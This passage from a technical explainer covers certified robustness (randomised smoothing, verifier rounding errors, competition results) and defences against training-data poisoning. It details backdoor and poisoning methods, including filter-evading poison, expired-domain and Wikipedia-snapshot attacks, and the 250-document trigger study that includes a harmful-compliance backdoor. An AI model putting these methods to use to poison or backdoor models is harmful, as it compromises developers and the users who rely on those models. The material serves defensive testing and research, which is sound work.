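where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The winning label keeps more than half the votes as long as *d* is less than

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*).

For example, with *p* = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, the certified radius *R* is about 0.32. If the attacker moves the image by 0.25, the winning label still gets at least 61% of the votes. A sharper formula also uses the runner-up's share *q*, giving *R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*)). The two formulas give the same radius when *q* = 1 − *p*.

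Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a real network, so testers estimate it from samples. They use one set of noisy copies to pick the label and a fresh set to find a high-confidence lower bound on *p*. Suppose all 100,000 copies in the fresh set get that label. If *p* were below 0.99993, the chance of this would be less than 0.1%, so the tester can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.99993. This gives a radius of about 3.8σ.

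This is the largest radius that 100,000 samples can give at that confidence, even if the classifier never errs. With 1,000 samples the maximum would be about 2.5σ, and ten million would raise it only to about 4.8σ. Increasing σ enlarges the radius more easily, but the classifier then has to recognise noisier images, so its accuracy falls. The confidence applies to each certificate separately, so among 10,000 certificates at 99.9% confidence, up to ten could be false on average.

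### Cost and certified accuracy compared

| | Bounds with branch-and-bound | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Model that the result covers | The network itself | The vote over noisy copies |
| Certainty | Complete, apart from rounding and software errors | Statistical, often 99.9% per certificate |
| Usual budget | ℓ∞ | Euclidean (ℓ2) |
| Work per image | Seconds to 1,000 seconds or more | Often 100,000 runs of the classifier |
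| Model size | Memory and time limit it | Any classifier the tester can run |

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that smoothing needs only enough memory for the model and that testers can divide the runs among any number of processors. It still takes a lot of computation, since a processor that handles 1,000 images a second needs 100 seconds for one certificate. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically certify only 500 images, or 1% of the ImageNet validation set.

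Smoothing has nevertheless worked on models and images that exact verifiers can't handle in general. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for Euclidean changes of up to 0.5, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by removing the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classification. On 500 images, 71% has a sampling error of about ±4 percentage points.

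The 71% on ImageNet and 35% on CIFAR-10 are for attackers with different budgets, so they don't show that smoothing gives stronger protection. An ℓ∞ change to *n* values can have a Euclidean length √*n* times its budget, so a Euclidean radius *R* guarantees safety only against ℓ∞ changes of up to *R*/√*n*. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, a radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.0013, which is a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale and too small for an ordinary image file to record.

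The Euclidean radius would have to be about 12.2 to cover the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on such a picture. Even if all 100,000 samples agreed, certifying that radius would require noise with a standard deviation of 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white, which would make the picture unrecognisable. Cullen and colleagues prove the general version of this conversion and warn that a certificate in one norm can give false confidence against an attacker who uses another. Converting in the opposite direction also gives a weak guarantee. A proof for ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255 guarantees safety only against Euclidean changes of up to 2/255, and altering one pixel value by two steps out of 255 would use up that whole budget.

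### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Suppose a network calculates

*y* = (*x* + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216.

In exact arithmetic *y* equals *x*, so *y* is positive whenever *x* is between 0.1 and 0.4. The usual 32-bit number format can't hold the fraction after the first addition, so the computer drops it and returns 0. The proof is correct for exact arithmetic, but the running program doesn't have the property it proves.

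Real networks are less extreme, but the problem still occurs in practice. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found images on which a complete verifier had declared a network robust, even though the network misclassified altered versions within the budget. A verifier can guard against this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and by allowing for rounding in the network's own calculation. PyRAT's developers say their tool, which came third in VNN-COMP 2026, accounts for floating-point errors when it runs on an ordinary processor.

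Rounding has also caused scoring problems in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a problem's limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the permitted set, and both counted as correct. In 2026 the input had to meet the limits exactly, and the organisers recalculated the output with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample that worked only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output earned full points but could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference software rounds too, so borderline cases may still depend on the machine.

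Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool gave 955 such answers, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, gave 94. α,β-CROWN gave one, in a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

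False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples, because anyone can run a counterexample through the network, while a false proof is usually discovered only if another tool finds an attack. In the set of small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. On the CIFAR-100 networks, ACT had proved only 35 properties and α,β-CROWN 127. The scores aren't enough to determine whether ACT is exceptionally good at transformers or some of its proofs are wrong, because the transformer set's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers.

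Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output each proof in a form that a separate program can check. Until then, a developer who depends on a proof has good reason to run a second, independently written verifier and to attack the model. One successful attack inside a certified budget would show that the verifier is faulty or was set up incorrectly.

### What exactly a certificate covers

A proof for one photograph covers only changes to that photograph, so each new photograph needs its own proof. Certified robust accuracy on a test set can be used to estimate accuracy on new images from the same source, with a sampling error of about one percentage point for 10,000 test images. The estimate does not extend to images from a different camera or country.

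This limit comes from the task, since nobody can specify the set of all pictures of cats. But the possible inputs to a controller that takes only a few numbers can be specified. The collision-avoidance properties cover whole regions of possible aircraft positions and speeds, and another VNN-COMP set requires proofs over the entire range of states of a small control system. Those networks have two to six inputs and at most 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems.

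For text, a proof may cover a different set of inputs from the one that matters. In the sentence-classification problems, another model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and used verifiers to try to prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. Other rewordings may lie outside the box, so a proof may not cover every paraphrase. Many points inside the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may not be a feasible attack.

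A certificate from randomised smoothing applies to the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, and not to the original classifier. Suppose the original classifier is right everywhere near an image except in one thin region. Noise hardly ever lands in that region, so the vote is nearly unanimous and the certified radius is large, but an attacker who moves the image into the region still fools the original classifier. If a company certifies the smoothed classifier and then saves money by deploying the original with a single run per image, the certificates do not apply to its product. Deploying the smoothed classifier with far fewer votes is also risky, because a small sample can produce a different winner.

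Proofs by bounds can have the same problem when developers simplify a network before verifying it. For VNN-COMP, researchers replaced the main part of an object detector with a much smaller network, and merged a tree of several database models into one. These changes are reasonable for a competition, but a proof about the simplified network doesn't apply to the original. Developers who want a guarantee for their product have to verify the version they ship, including any quantization and preprocessing.

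### Are certificates worth having?

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. They mainly object that a certificate shows how far an input is from one with a different label, but not whether the label is right or whether someone has already altered the input.

A wrong prediction can have a larger certified radius than a correct one. In the linear model, the original input (0.6, 0.4) is classified correctly and has a certified Euclidean radius of 0.134. An attacker who can move it by 0.3 in the most damaging direction lowers the score to −0.37. The altered input is misclassified but has a certified radius of 0.166, so a system that trusted inputs with large radii would prefer it to the original. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that assigns every input the same label, which is useless even though all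 its predictions can be certified.

Mangal and colleagues would not dispute the calculation, but they state the guarantee conditionally. If the attacker can move an input by at most ε, and the system certifies the input it receives for a radius of ε, then its answer is the same as for the unaltered input. In the example, an attacker limited to a change of 0.12 could not have produced the wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues accept this conditional guarantee too, but the two groups disagree about whether the owner of a deployed system can know that attackers will stay within ε. When a stranger uploads an image, the owner rarely has any reason to think the change is that small.

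The objection is much weaker before deployment. Testers know the correct labels and start from unaltered images. Certified robust accuracy counts an image only if the model labels it correctly and is proved robust on it. The classifier that always gives the same label would score 10% on a balanced set with ten classes. Mangal and colleagues prove that, on average over new inputs, a model's accuracy under any attack within the budget is at least its certified robust accuracy if inputs of different classes are far enough apart.

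They also propose using certificates in deployment, by having the system reject any input it can't certify or pass it to a person. At 8/255, the best CIFAR-10 network in the table above would then correctly classify only 35% of ordinary images without help. This may be acceptable if rejected inputs take little effort to handle, but few products could work that way.

Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers, because a published radius lets them skip the region where no change can succeed. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This is sensible for a system that outsiders can only query, since giving them the radius has little benefit. Their argument doesn't count against certifying, though, because an attacker with full access can calculate the radius anyway, and changes inside it fail whether or not the attacker knows the radius.

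Cullen and colleagues also fear that the word "guaranteed" will lead companies to drop other protections. This concern is harder to assess, because they support it mainly by analogy with differential privacy, a mathematical method of protecting personal data that companies have sometimes used as advertising. They don't report a case in which a certificate led a company to neglect security. Their practical advice has better support from the same field. When programmers began to deploy differential privacy, they found rounding errors and other leaks that the mathematics had not covered, and shared, audited code helped to address them. Cullen and colleagues want such code for certification too, along with comparisons of computational cost that include smoothing and Lipschitz methods, which VNN-COMP leaves out.

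## Checking training data before it is used

Attacking a finished model, or proving properties of it, shows how it responds to altered inputs but reveals little about whether someone tampered with its training data. Before training, developers can check that the files are the ones they meant to use and, separately, that the files are harmless. Both checks are needed because a file can contain poison that someone added before the developer chose it.

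### Checking that the data is unchanged

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single character gives an entirely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer who chooses a dataset can therefore record its hash, calculate the hash again just before training, and reject the data if the two differ.

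A hash check fails if the attacker can also change the recorded hash. For example, someone who breaks into a download server could replace both a file and the hash published beside it. To guard against this, publishers can put all the hashes in one list, called a manifest, and sign it with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the secret key's owner signed exactly that list.

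It also helps to record where each item came from and when, which the European standard ETSI EN 304 223 also covers. If a developer later learns that a website changed hands in March, they can use these records to find and remove everything collected from it since. Access control limits who can alter the data. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a non-profit organisation for software security, recommends storing training data in separate areas that only the people who work with it can open, and keeping logs that would reveal suspicious changes, such as edits outside office hours.

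### Web datasets that change after publication

An attacker who buys a domain listed in a web dataset can replace its images, though not the captions in the list. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured the cost of doing this with expired domains. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (roughly 41,000) or COYO-700M (roughly 75,000). On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because some domains had expired during the nearly year-long collection.

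Such small shares can be enough to change how a model behaves. The researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M without changing the captions. The trained model misclassified a chosen image as they intended in 60% of trials. They also bought some of the expired domains and counted visitors without serving any poisoned data. They recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned, but found no evidence that anyone had already carried out such an attack.

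If the dataset's publisher includes a hash of each original image, the download program can discard any image that no longer matches. Six of the datasets now come with such hashes. This check blocks images substituted by anyone who takes over a domain after the publisher calculated the hashes, but it also removes images that changed for harmless reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the others. A "perceptual" hash tolerates such changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

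Hashes are also useless if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each and found only one that checked them.

A hash gives no protection against poison that was present when the publisher calculated it. Many developers train on Wikipedia's regular snapshots of its articles, which a program copies in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if someone reverts it minutes later. The poisoned snapshot would still match its published hash. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this attack could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, although they expected bans and limits on editing to prevent attacks on that scale. They also estimated that volunteers revert about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within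 a day, so waiting before finalising the snapshot is a better defence than hashing it.

### Downloaded models

Developers can check a pre-trained model in the same way. Besides its weights, a model usually comes with a tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), configuration files and code for running it. A change to any of these can alter the model's behaviour, so OWASP says that a check has to cover every file the model needs. It also advises developers to record a hash of the approved weights after training and check the weights against it before deployment and after each update. Quantizing a model changes its weights, so the quantized version needs its own hash.

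A valid signature proves who published the model and that nobody has altered it since. The signature is still valid if the publisher planted a backdoor or unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

### Filters for unusual or mislabelled examples

To find harmful data, developers often look for examples that differ from the rest. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes the usual procedure. The developer computes some statistics of the dataset, such as the average example of each class, and uses them to score how unusual each example is. The developer then discards the highest-scoring examples, perhaps 5% of each class, and trains on the rest. The table lists the five filters tested in the paper and two methods designed to find backdoors.

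| Check | What makes an example suspicious | Needs a model trained on the suspect data? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to centre | It is far from the average of its class | No |
| Slab | It is far from its class average along the line joining the two class averages | No |
| Nearest neighbours | Its fifth-nearest neighbour is far away | No |
| Singular value decomposition | It does not fit the few directions in which most of the data varies | No |
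| Loss | The model's prediction disagrees with its label | Yes |
| Spectral signatures | It stands out in the direction in which the model's internal values vary most | Yes |
| Activation clustering | Its internal values belong to a separate, usually smaller, group | Yes |

The loss filter checks labels automatically by training a model on all the data and discarding the examples the model fits worst. It can miss poisoned examples, because the model may learn their wrong labels and so have low loss on them.

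### Spectral signatures

Some backdoor triggers are a single pixel, which barely changes the image's distance from other images. But a network trained on such images learns to treat the pixel as strong evidence for the attacker's class, and therefore amplifies it in its internal values. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) uses this effect to detect poisoned training images.

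1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each image *x* in a class, record the list of numbers *R*(*x*) that one of the network's last layers computes.
3. Subtract the class average *R̄* from each list, and find the direction *v* in which the results vary most.
4. Score each image by τ = ((*R*(*x*) − *R̄*) · *v*)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

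For example, suppose 95 clean images have the value 0 in the direction *v* and five poisoned ones have the value 10. The average is 0.5, so each clean image scores 0.25 and each poisoned one 90.25.

In tests on CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000 made the network misclassify about 90% of test images with the trigger. After filtering and retraining, the misclassification rate was within one percentage point of a clean network's. The same calculation on the original pixels did not find the poisoned images.

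The developer has to guess the maximum number of poisoned images, because the method removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a guess of 250, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total. If the guess is right, at least 3,500 of those are clean.

Small amounts of poison are also harder to separate. Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if the averages of the clean and poisoned examples are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ is an upper limit on the spread of each group in any direction. This distance is about 11σ when 5% of the class is poisoned and 77σ when 0.1% is. The method may still work at shorter distances, but the proof does not cover them.

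### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also train a network on the suspect data. They record its last hidden layer's values for each training example, separate them by class, and compress each list to a few numbers. They then use k-means, a standard algorithm, to divide each class into two groups.

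K-means always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the developer still has to decide whether either is poison. The groups' relative sizes are one sign, because clean classes tended to split roughly in half, while over 99% of the poison in a poisoned class usually ended up in a group of its own. The developer can also train a new model without the suspicious group and use it to classify that group. If the model classifies most of the group's "speed limit" signs as stop signs, they are probably poison. A third option is to look at the average image of each group.

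*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the clean and poisoned groups are hard to separate when the trigger is subtle, such as a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10.

Both methods require training a model on data the developer doesn't yet trust. This takes little compute for a small image classifier but a lot for a large language model. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of program code, and its method also starts by training a model on the supplied data.

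### Poison designed to pass the filters

Koh and colleagues found that none of the older poisoning attacks they tried got past their five filters. They then designed new attacks that took the filters into account.

One of their techniques was to place poisoned examples close together. Suppose the clean examples of a class have values from 1 to 5, and an attacker adds one at 20. It is at least 15 away from every clean example, so the nearest-neighbour filter removes it. If the attacker adds six copies at 20 instead, each has five neighbours at distance zero, and the filter rates them as more normal than any clean example.

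This doesn't work against a filter based on the class average, because a few poisoned examples hardly move the average. Against such filters, the attacker searches for the most damaging examples that the filters would accept.

With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. They had almost no effect on a classifier that told handwritten ones from sevens, so the danger depends on the task. The models were simple linear classifiers, and the attacker knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. Few real attackers know that much, but the experiment shows that training data passing a filter designed to stop older attacks is only weak evidence of security.

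### Filters for language-model data

Developers who train language models on web pages already use filters to remove spam, duplicates and badly written text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such filters would also remove poison that an attacker posts in public comment sections. They inserted the poisoned comments into stored copies of web pages instead of posting them on real sites.

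They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages, and 71.9% of the inserted comments survived conversion to plain text. Of the pages with these comments, 5.5% passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about 0.13% that poison aimed at a random page reaches the training set. To get 250 poisoned documents into the set, an attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

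The filters removed 94.5% of the pages with poisoned comments and 92.8% of comparable pages with ordinary comments. They removed pages mostly for low quality, so the share of poisoned pages hardly changed after filtering.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed text and code with deliberate errors to programs that collect web pages. Human reviewers found errors in 66.5% of a sample of its code. But 93.6% of the code passed the filters used for StarCoder2, a language model for programming, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. These filters check the code's form, not whether it is correct. The researchers also tried six language models as reviewers, but all six agreed with the human reviewers much less than the humans agreed with each other.

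Similar tools trap data collectors in endless generated pages. Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share of one tool's pages that passed the filters from 16.4% to 91.9%. Pages from these tools have entered Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and one page has reached FineWeb, a published training set. This shows that unwanted text can get into training data, but not that it has changed any model's behaviour.

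Some poison is easy to filter. *Winter Soldier* (2025) did not try to disguise its poisoned text, and a standard quality classifier rated all of it as low quality. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for image-text datasets, found an average of 98.4% of the poison in 19 poisoned datasets and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean examples.

Fine-tuning data can be harder to check. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones, then tried to detect the poison with three anomaly detectors and a language model as judge. Most versions of these filters found none of the poisoned examples, which looked like ordinary questions and answers on the subject.

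Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, instructed a language model to admire a particular subject, such as Ronald Reagan, while it wrote short answers to ordinary questions. They removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject, but other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still came to favour it. When asked for its favourite in various categories, one model named Reagan 80% of the time after a random tenth of the training data was removed. The rate was still 64% after a language model given an exact description of the attack filtered the data, and 60% after a language model paraphrased every answer.

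None of the 11 defences the researchers tried reliably stopped the attack. These included spectral signatures and activation clustering, which are designed to use values from a model trained on the suspect data. The researchers used values from a separate language model instead, so they did not test either method as designed. The attack also needs a high proportion of poisoned data. Most of the datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers, and the effect depended on the poison's share of the data, not on the number of examples. It is therefore a more realistic threat to a developer who gets a whole fine-tuning set from one supplier than to one who collects small contributions from many people.

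### Why most flagged documents are clean

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose a training set of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments mentioned earlier. A filter that catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones would flag about 248 poisoned documents and 100,000 clean ones.

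| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 247.5 | 2.5 |
| Clean documents | About 100,000 | About 99.9 million |

Only about 0.25% of the flagged documents are poisoned, and on average two or three poisoned documents remain in the training set. Half the flagged documents would be poisoned if the filter wrongly flagged only about one in 400,000 clean documents.

The filter may still be worth using. Deleting everything it flags discards 0.1% of the data and removes nearly all the poisoned documents. With *TraceGuard*'s error rates, deletion would discard 5.4% of the data and leave about four poisoned documents. But reviewing 100,000 flagged documents by hand, at a minute each, would take one person about ten months.

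The number of flags also doesn't show whether an attack happened. A clean dataset of this size would produce about 100,000 flags, give or take a few hundred by chance, so another 247 would not stand out.

The average of two or three remaining documents applies only if the filter's errors are spread evenly. If the attacker made all 250 documents from one template, the filter might catch all of them or none. An attacker who knows that 1% get through can also plant 25,000 documents instead of 250.

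### Testing a filter with seeded poison

Developers rarely know how much poison their data contains, so they have to add known poisoned examples to measure how well a filter works. The tester makes examples that fit the threat model, adds them to a copy of the real data, and runs the copy through the filter with the settings the developer will use. The share of the added examples that the filter removes is an estimate of its detection rate. Nearly all the other documents are presumably clean, so the share of those it removes approximates its false-alarm rate. The tester has to keep a list of the added examples and make sure none gets into the real training set.

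Testers should add the seeds at the point where an attacker's data would enter. Graf and colleagues found, for example, that conversion to plain text removes the text in automatically placed web advertisements. A tester who planted such text after the conversion would be testing the filter against an attack that could not reach it. Running a clean version of each seed through the same process also helps. In the comment experiment, this comparison showed that the filters removed almost as many harmless pages as poisoned ones.

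The 3/*n* bound for failed attacks applies here too, so a filter that removes every one of 300 independent seeds probably misses at most about 1% of poison of that kind. The result doesn't apply to other kinds of poison. Draganov and colleagues tested two of their simpler filters, one based on unusual word frequencies and the other on a language model's judgment. Both caught all the poison in a standard backdoor attack that inserts the word "BadMagick". Against Phantom Transfer, the first caught at most 5.1% of the poison and the second at most 1.2%. These rates were similar to or lower than the rates at which the filters flagged clean data.

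A tester who had used only "BadMagick" seeds would have reported a perfect detection rate for both filters. A better test also includes seeds designed to get past the filter by someone who knows how it works, like those Koh and colleagues made. Even if the filter catches those too, another attacker may find a kind of poison that the tester did not try.

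## Planting poison in training runs to measure its effect

To find out how planted examples that get past a filter would affect a model, a developer has to train models on deliberately poisoned data and then attack them, because counting the examples the filter removes does not measure that effect. The experiment has four steps.

1. Choose a type of poison and a dose that fit the threat model.
2. Train several models on clean data and several on the same data with the poison added. Give each run a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples.
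3. Measure each model's attack success rate and ordinary accuracy. For a backdoor, test inputs both with and without the trigger.
4. Repeat all the runs with the security control switched on.

Suppose the attack succeeds on 80% of test inputs in the poisoned models and 1% in the clean ones, and the control cuts the 80% to 8%. The control then prevents most of the attack's successes. If it also lowers the clean models' accuracy by two points, that loss is a drawback. But if the attack had succeeded on only 9% of inputs without the control, a rate of 8% with it would be no evidence that the control works.

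### Gradient matching

An attacker who wants a classifier to label a particular photograph of an otter as a dog could add that photograph to the training set with the label "dog", but a reviewer would probably notice. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) got a similar effect using correctly labelled photographs of dogs, altered so slightly that a reviewer would not object.

At each training step, the algorithm moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. Let *g* be the gradient that the mislabelled otter would contribute, and *h* the total gradient from the altered dogs. The attacker adjusts the dogs' pixels until *h* points in nearly the same direction as *g*, so that learning from the dogs also teaches the model the wrong answer for the otter. The quantity to minimise is

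*B* = 1 − (*g* · *h*) / (‖*g*‖ ‖*h*‖),

which is 0 when the directions match and 1 when they are at right angles. In a model with two weights, let *g* be (3, 4). If the unaltered dogs give *h* = (4, −3), then *B* is 1 and they teach the model nothing about the otter. If the alterations change *h* to (4, 3), *B* falls to 1 − 24/25 = 0.04.

The attacker computes these gradients on an ordinary trained model and keeps its weights fixed. The search takes 250 steps from each of eight random starts, and the attacker uses the set of images with the lowest *B*. Solving the problem exactly would be much harder, because every change to the poison also changes the final weights. Gradient matching took less than four hours to poison ImageNet. The researchers estimated that an earlier method, which simulated a few training steps, would have needed over 500 days on one graphics processor.

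Developers often crop, shift and flip training images at random, a practice called augmentation. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images altered, augmentation cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. When the attacker applied the same kinds of random change while designing the poison, the rate rose to 91.25%. Testing augmentation only against the original poison would therefore have overstated how well it protects against attacks.

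Each of these figures required training 80 new models, eight on the poisoned dataset for each of ten target images. Someone testing evasion can try thousands of inputs on one model, but poison acts only through training, so every repetition needs a new model. Even 80 runs can give an imprecise estimate. The standard error of the 32.5% was 12.3 percentage points, compared with 5.2 if the runs had been independent, probably because some targets were much easier to attack than others.

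On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 80% of the time by altering 0.05% of the images by at most 8/255. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to the gradients to limit the influence of any one example, weakened the attack on CIFAR-10. But reducing the attack's success rate below 15% also lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 20 points.

### How the test setup changed the results

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) re-created the published tests of four older attacks, then ran all four under common rules. Every altered image had to stay within 8/255 of the original, and each CIFAR-10 figure came from 100 trials with randomly chosen targets. For fine-tuning, the attacker altered 25 of 2,500 images and knew the pre-trained part of the network. For training from scratch, the attacker altered 500 of 50,000 images, and the result is averaged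 over three network designs.

| Attack | Success in the original setup (%) | Standard test, fine-tuning (%) | Standard test, from scratch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 0.7 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10 | 2.7 |

Several features of the original tests favoured the attacks. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51% when the victim used a more common training algorithm and data augmentation, and to 7% when the target photograph was a mirror image of the one the attacker had planned for. The hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate fell to 18% on a more modern network. Some "clean-label" images were so distorted that a reviewer would have rejected them. The comparison is partly unfair to feature collision and convex polytope, which were designed for fine-tuning, but both also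 did much worse in the standard fine-tuning test.

The low figures were still weak evidence that training from scratch was safe, because gradient matching succeeded in 26% of trials in the same test. Geiping and colleagues reached 41% by designing the poison on six models of three types. This raised success against one network design from 8% to 35%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also kept the poisoned share at 1% while changing the size of the training set. They found that success rates changed considerably but without a consistent trend, and concluded that results at the same poisoned percentage are not comparable across datasets of different sizes.

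### The 250-document study

For language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data. The main evidence is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), which reports an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the standard amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data and used three seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

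Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pre-training. They could not have tested at that stage whether a trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests, because the model would not yet have learned to refuse them.

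They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A perplexity of 200 means each token is as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 200 equally likely ones. They compared the models' continuations of 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training for every model size and amount of data. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, especially with 500 documents.

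A larger model learns more from each example but is also trained on more clean data, so these two effects might have cancelled out. At a fixed model size, runs with half and twice the usual data gave similar results, which suggests that the amount of clean data has little effect by itself.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in cheaper experiments. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-looking words. Whether poison made up 0.1% or 5% of the data, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. For that experiment they fitted a curve to the attack success rate,

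success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*b*),

where *n* is the size of the fine-tuning set and *b* is the number of poisoned examples. The curve gives these values:

| Fine-tuning set | Success with 10 poisoned examples (%) | Success with 30 poisoned examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 78 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 76 |

Training on a hundred times more data hardly weakens an attack that uses 30 poisoned examples, but it cuts success by almost two thirds when the attack uses only ten. "Near-constant" therefore describes the number of poisoned examples needed for a strong attack better than the number needed for a weak one. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results.

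The study does not establish that 250 documents could plant a more complicated behaviour. Anthropic itself limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models, and that producing gibberish is very different from following a hidden instruction to steal data.

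The researchers also didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. They did try to remove the language-switching backdoor by fine-tuning the Pythia model to answer German questions in English, which cut the attack's success almost to zero. But that training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted may be unable to choose such an effective remedy.

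### Percentages and counts

If the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents, a developer who plans doses as percentages can draw the wrong conclusion from a small trial. This could happen if the trial uses a million documents and the production run will use a billion.

| Training set | 250 documents as a share | Documents in a 0.001% dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million documents | 0.025% | 10 |
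| 1 billion documents | 0.000025% | 10,000 |

In the trial, 250 poisoned documents, or 0.025% of the training set, plant the backdoor. An attacker may also need only 250 in the production run, which uses 1,000 times as many documents. A developer who assumes the percentage stays the same would estimate 250,000, and may decide that no attacker could place so many.

Percentages can also make a control look better than it is. At a dose of 0.001%, the small trial contains ten poisoned documents, probably too few to plant the backdoor even without a control. If the attack fails, that is no evidence that the control would stop the 10,000 poisoned documents that the same percentage allows in the production run. The developer cannot copy the production percentage of 0.000025% either, because it amounts to a quarter of a document in the trial's one million.

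### Extensions in 2026

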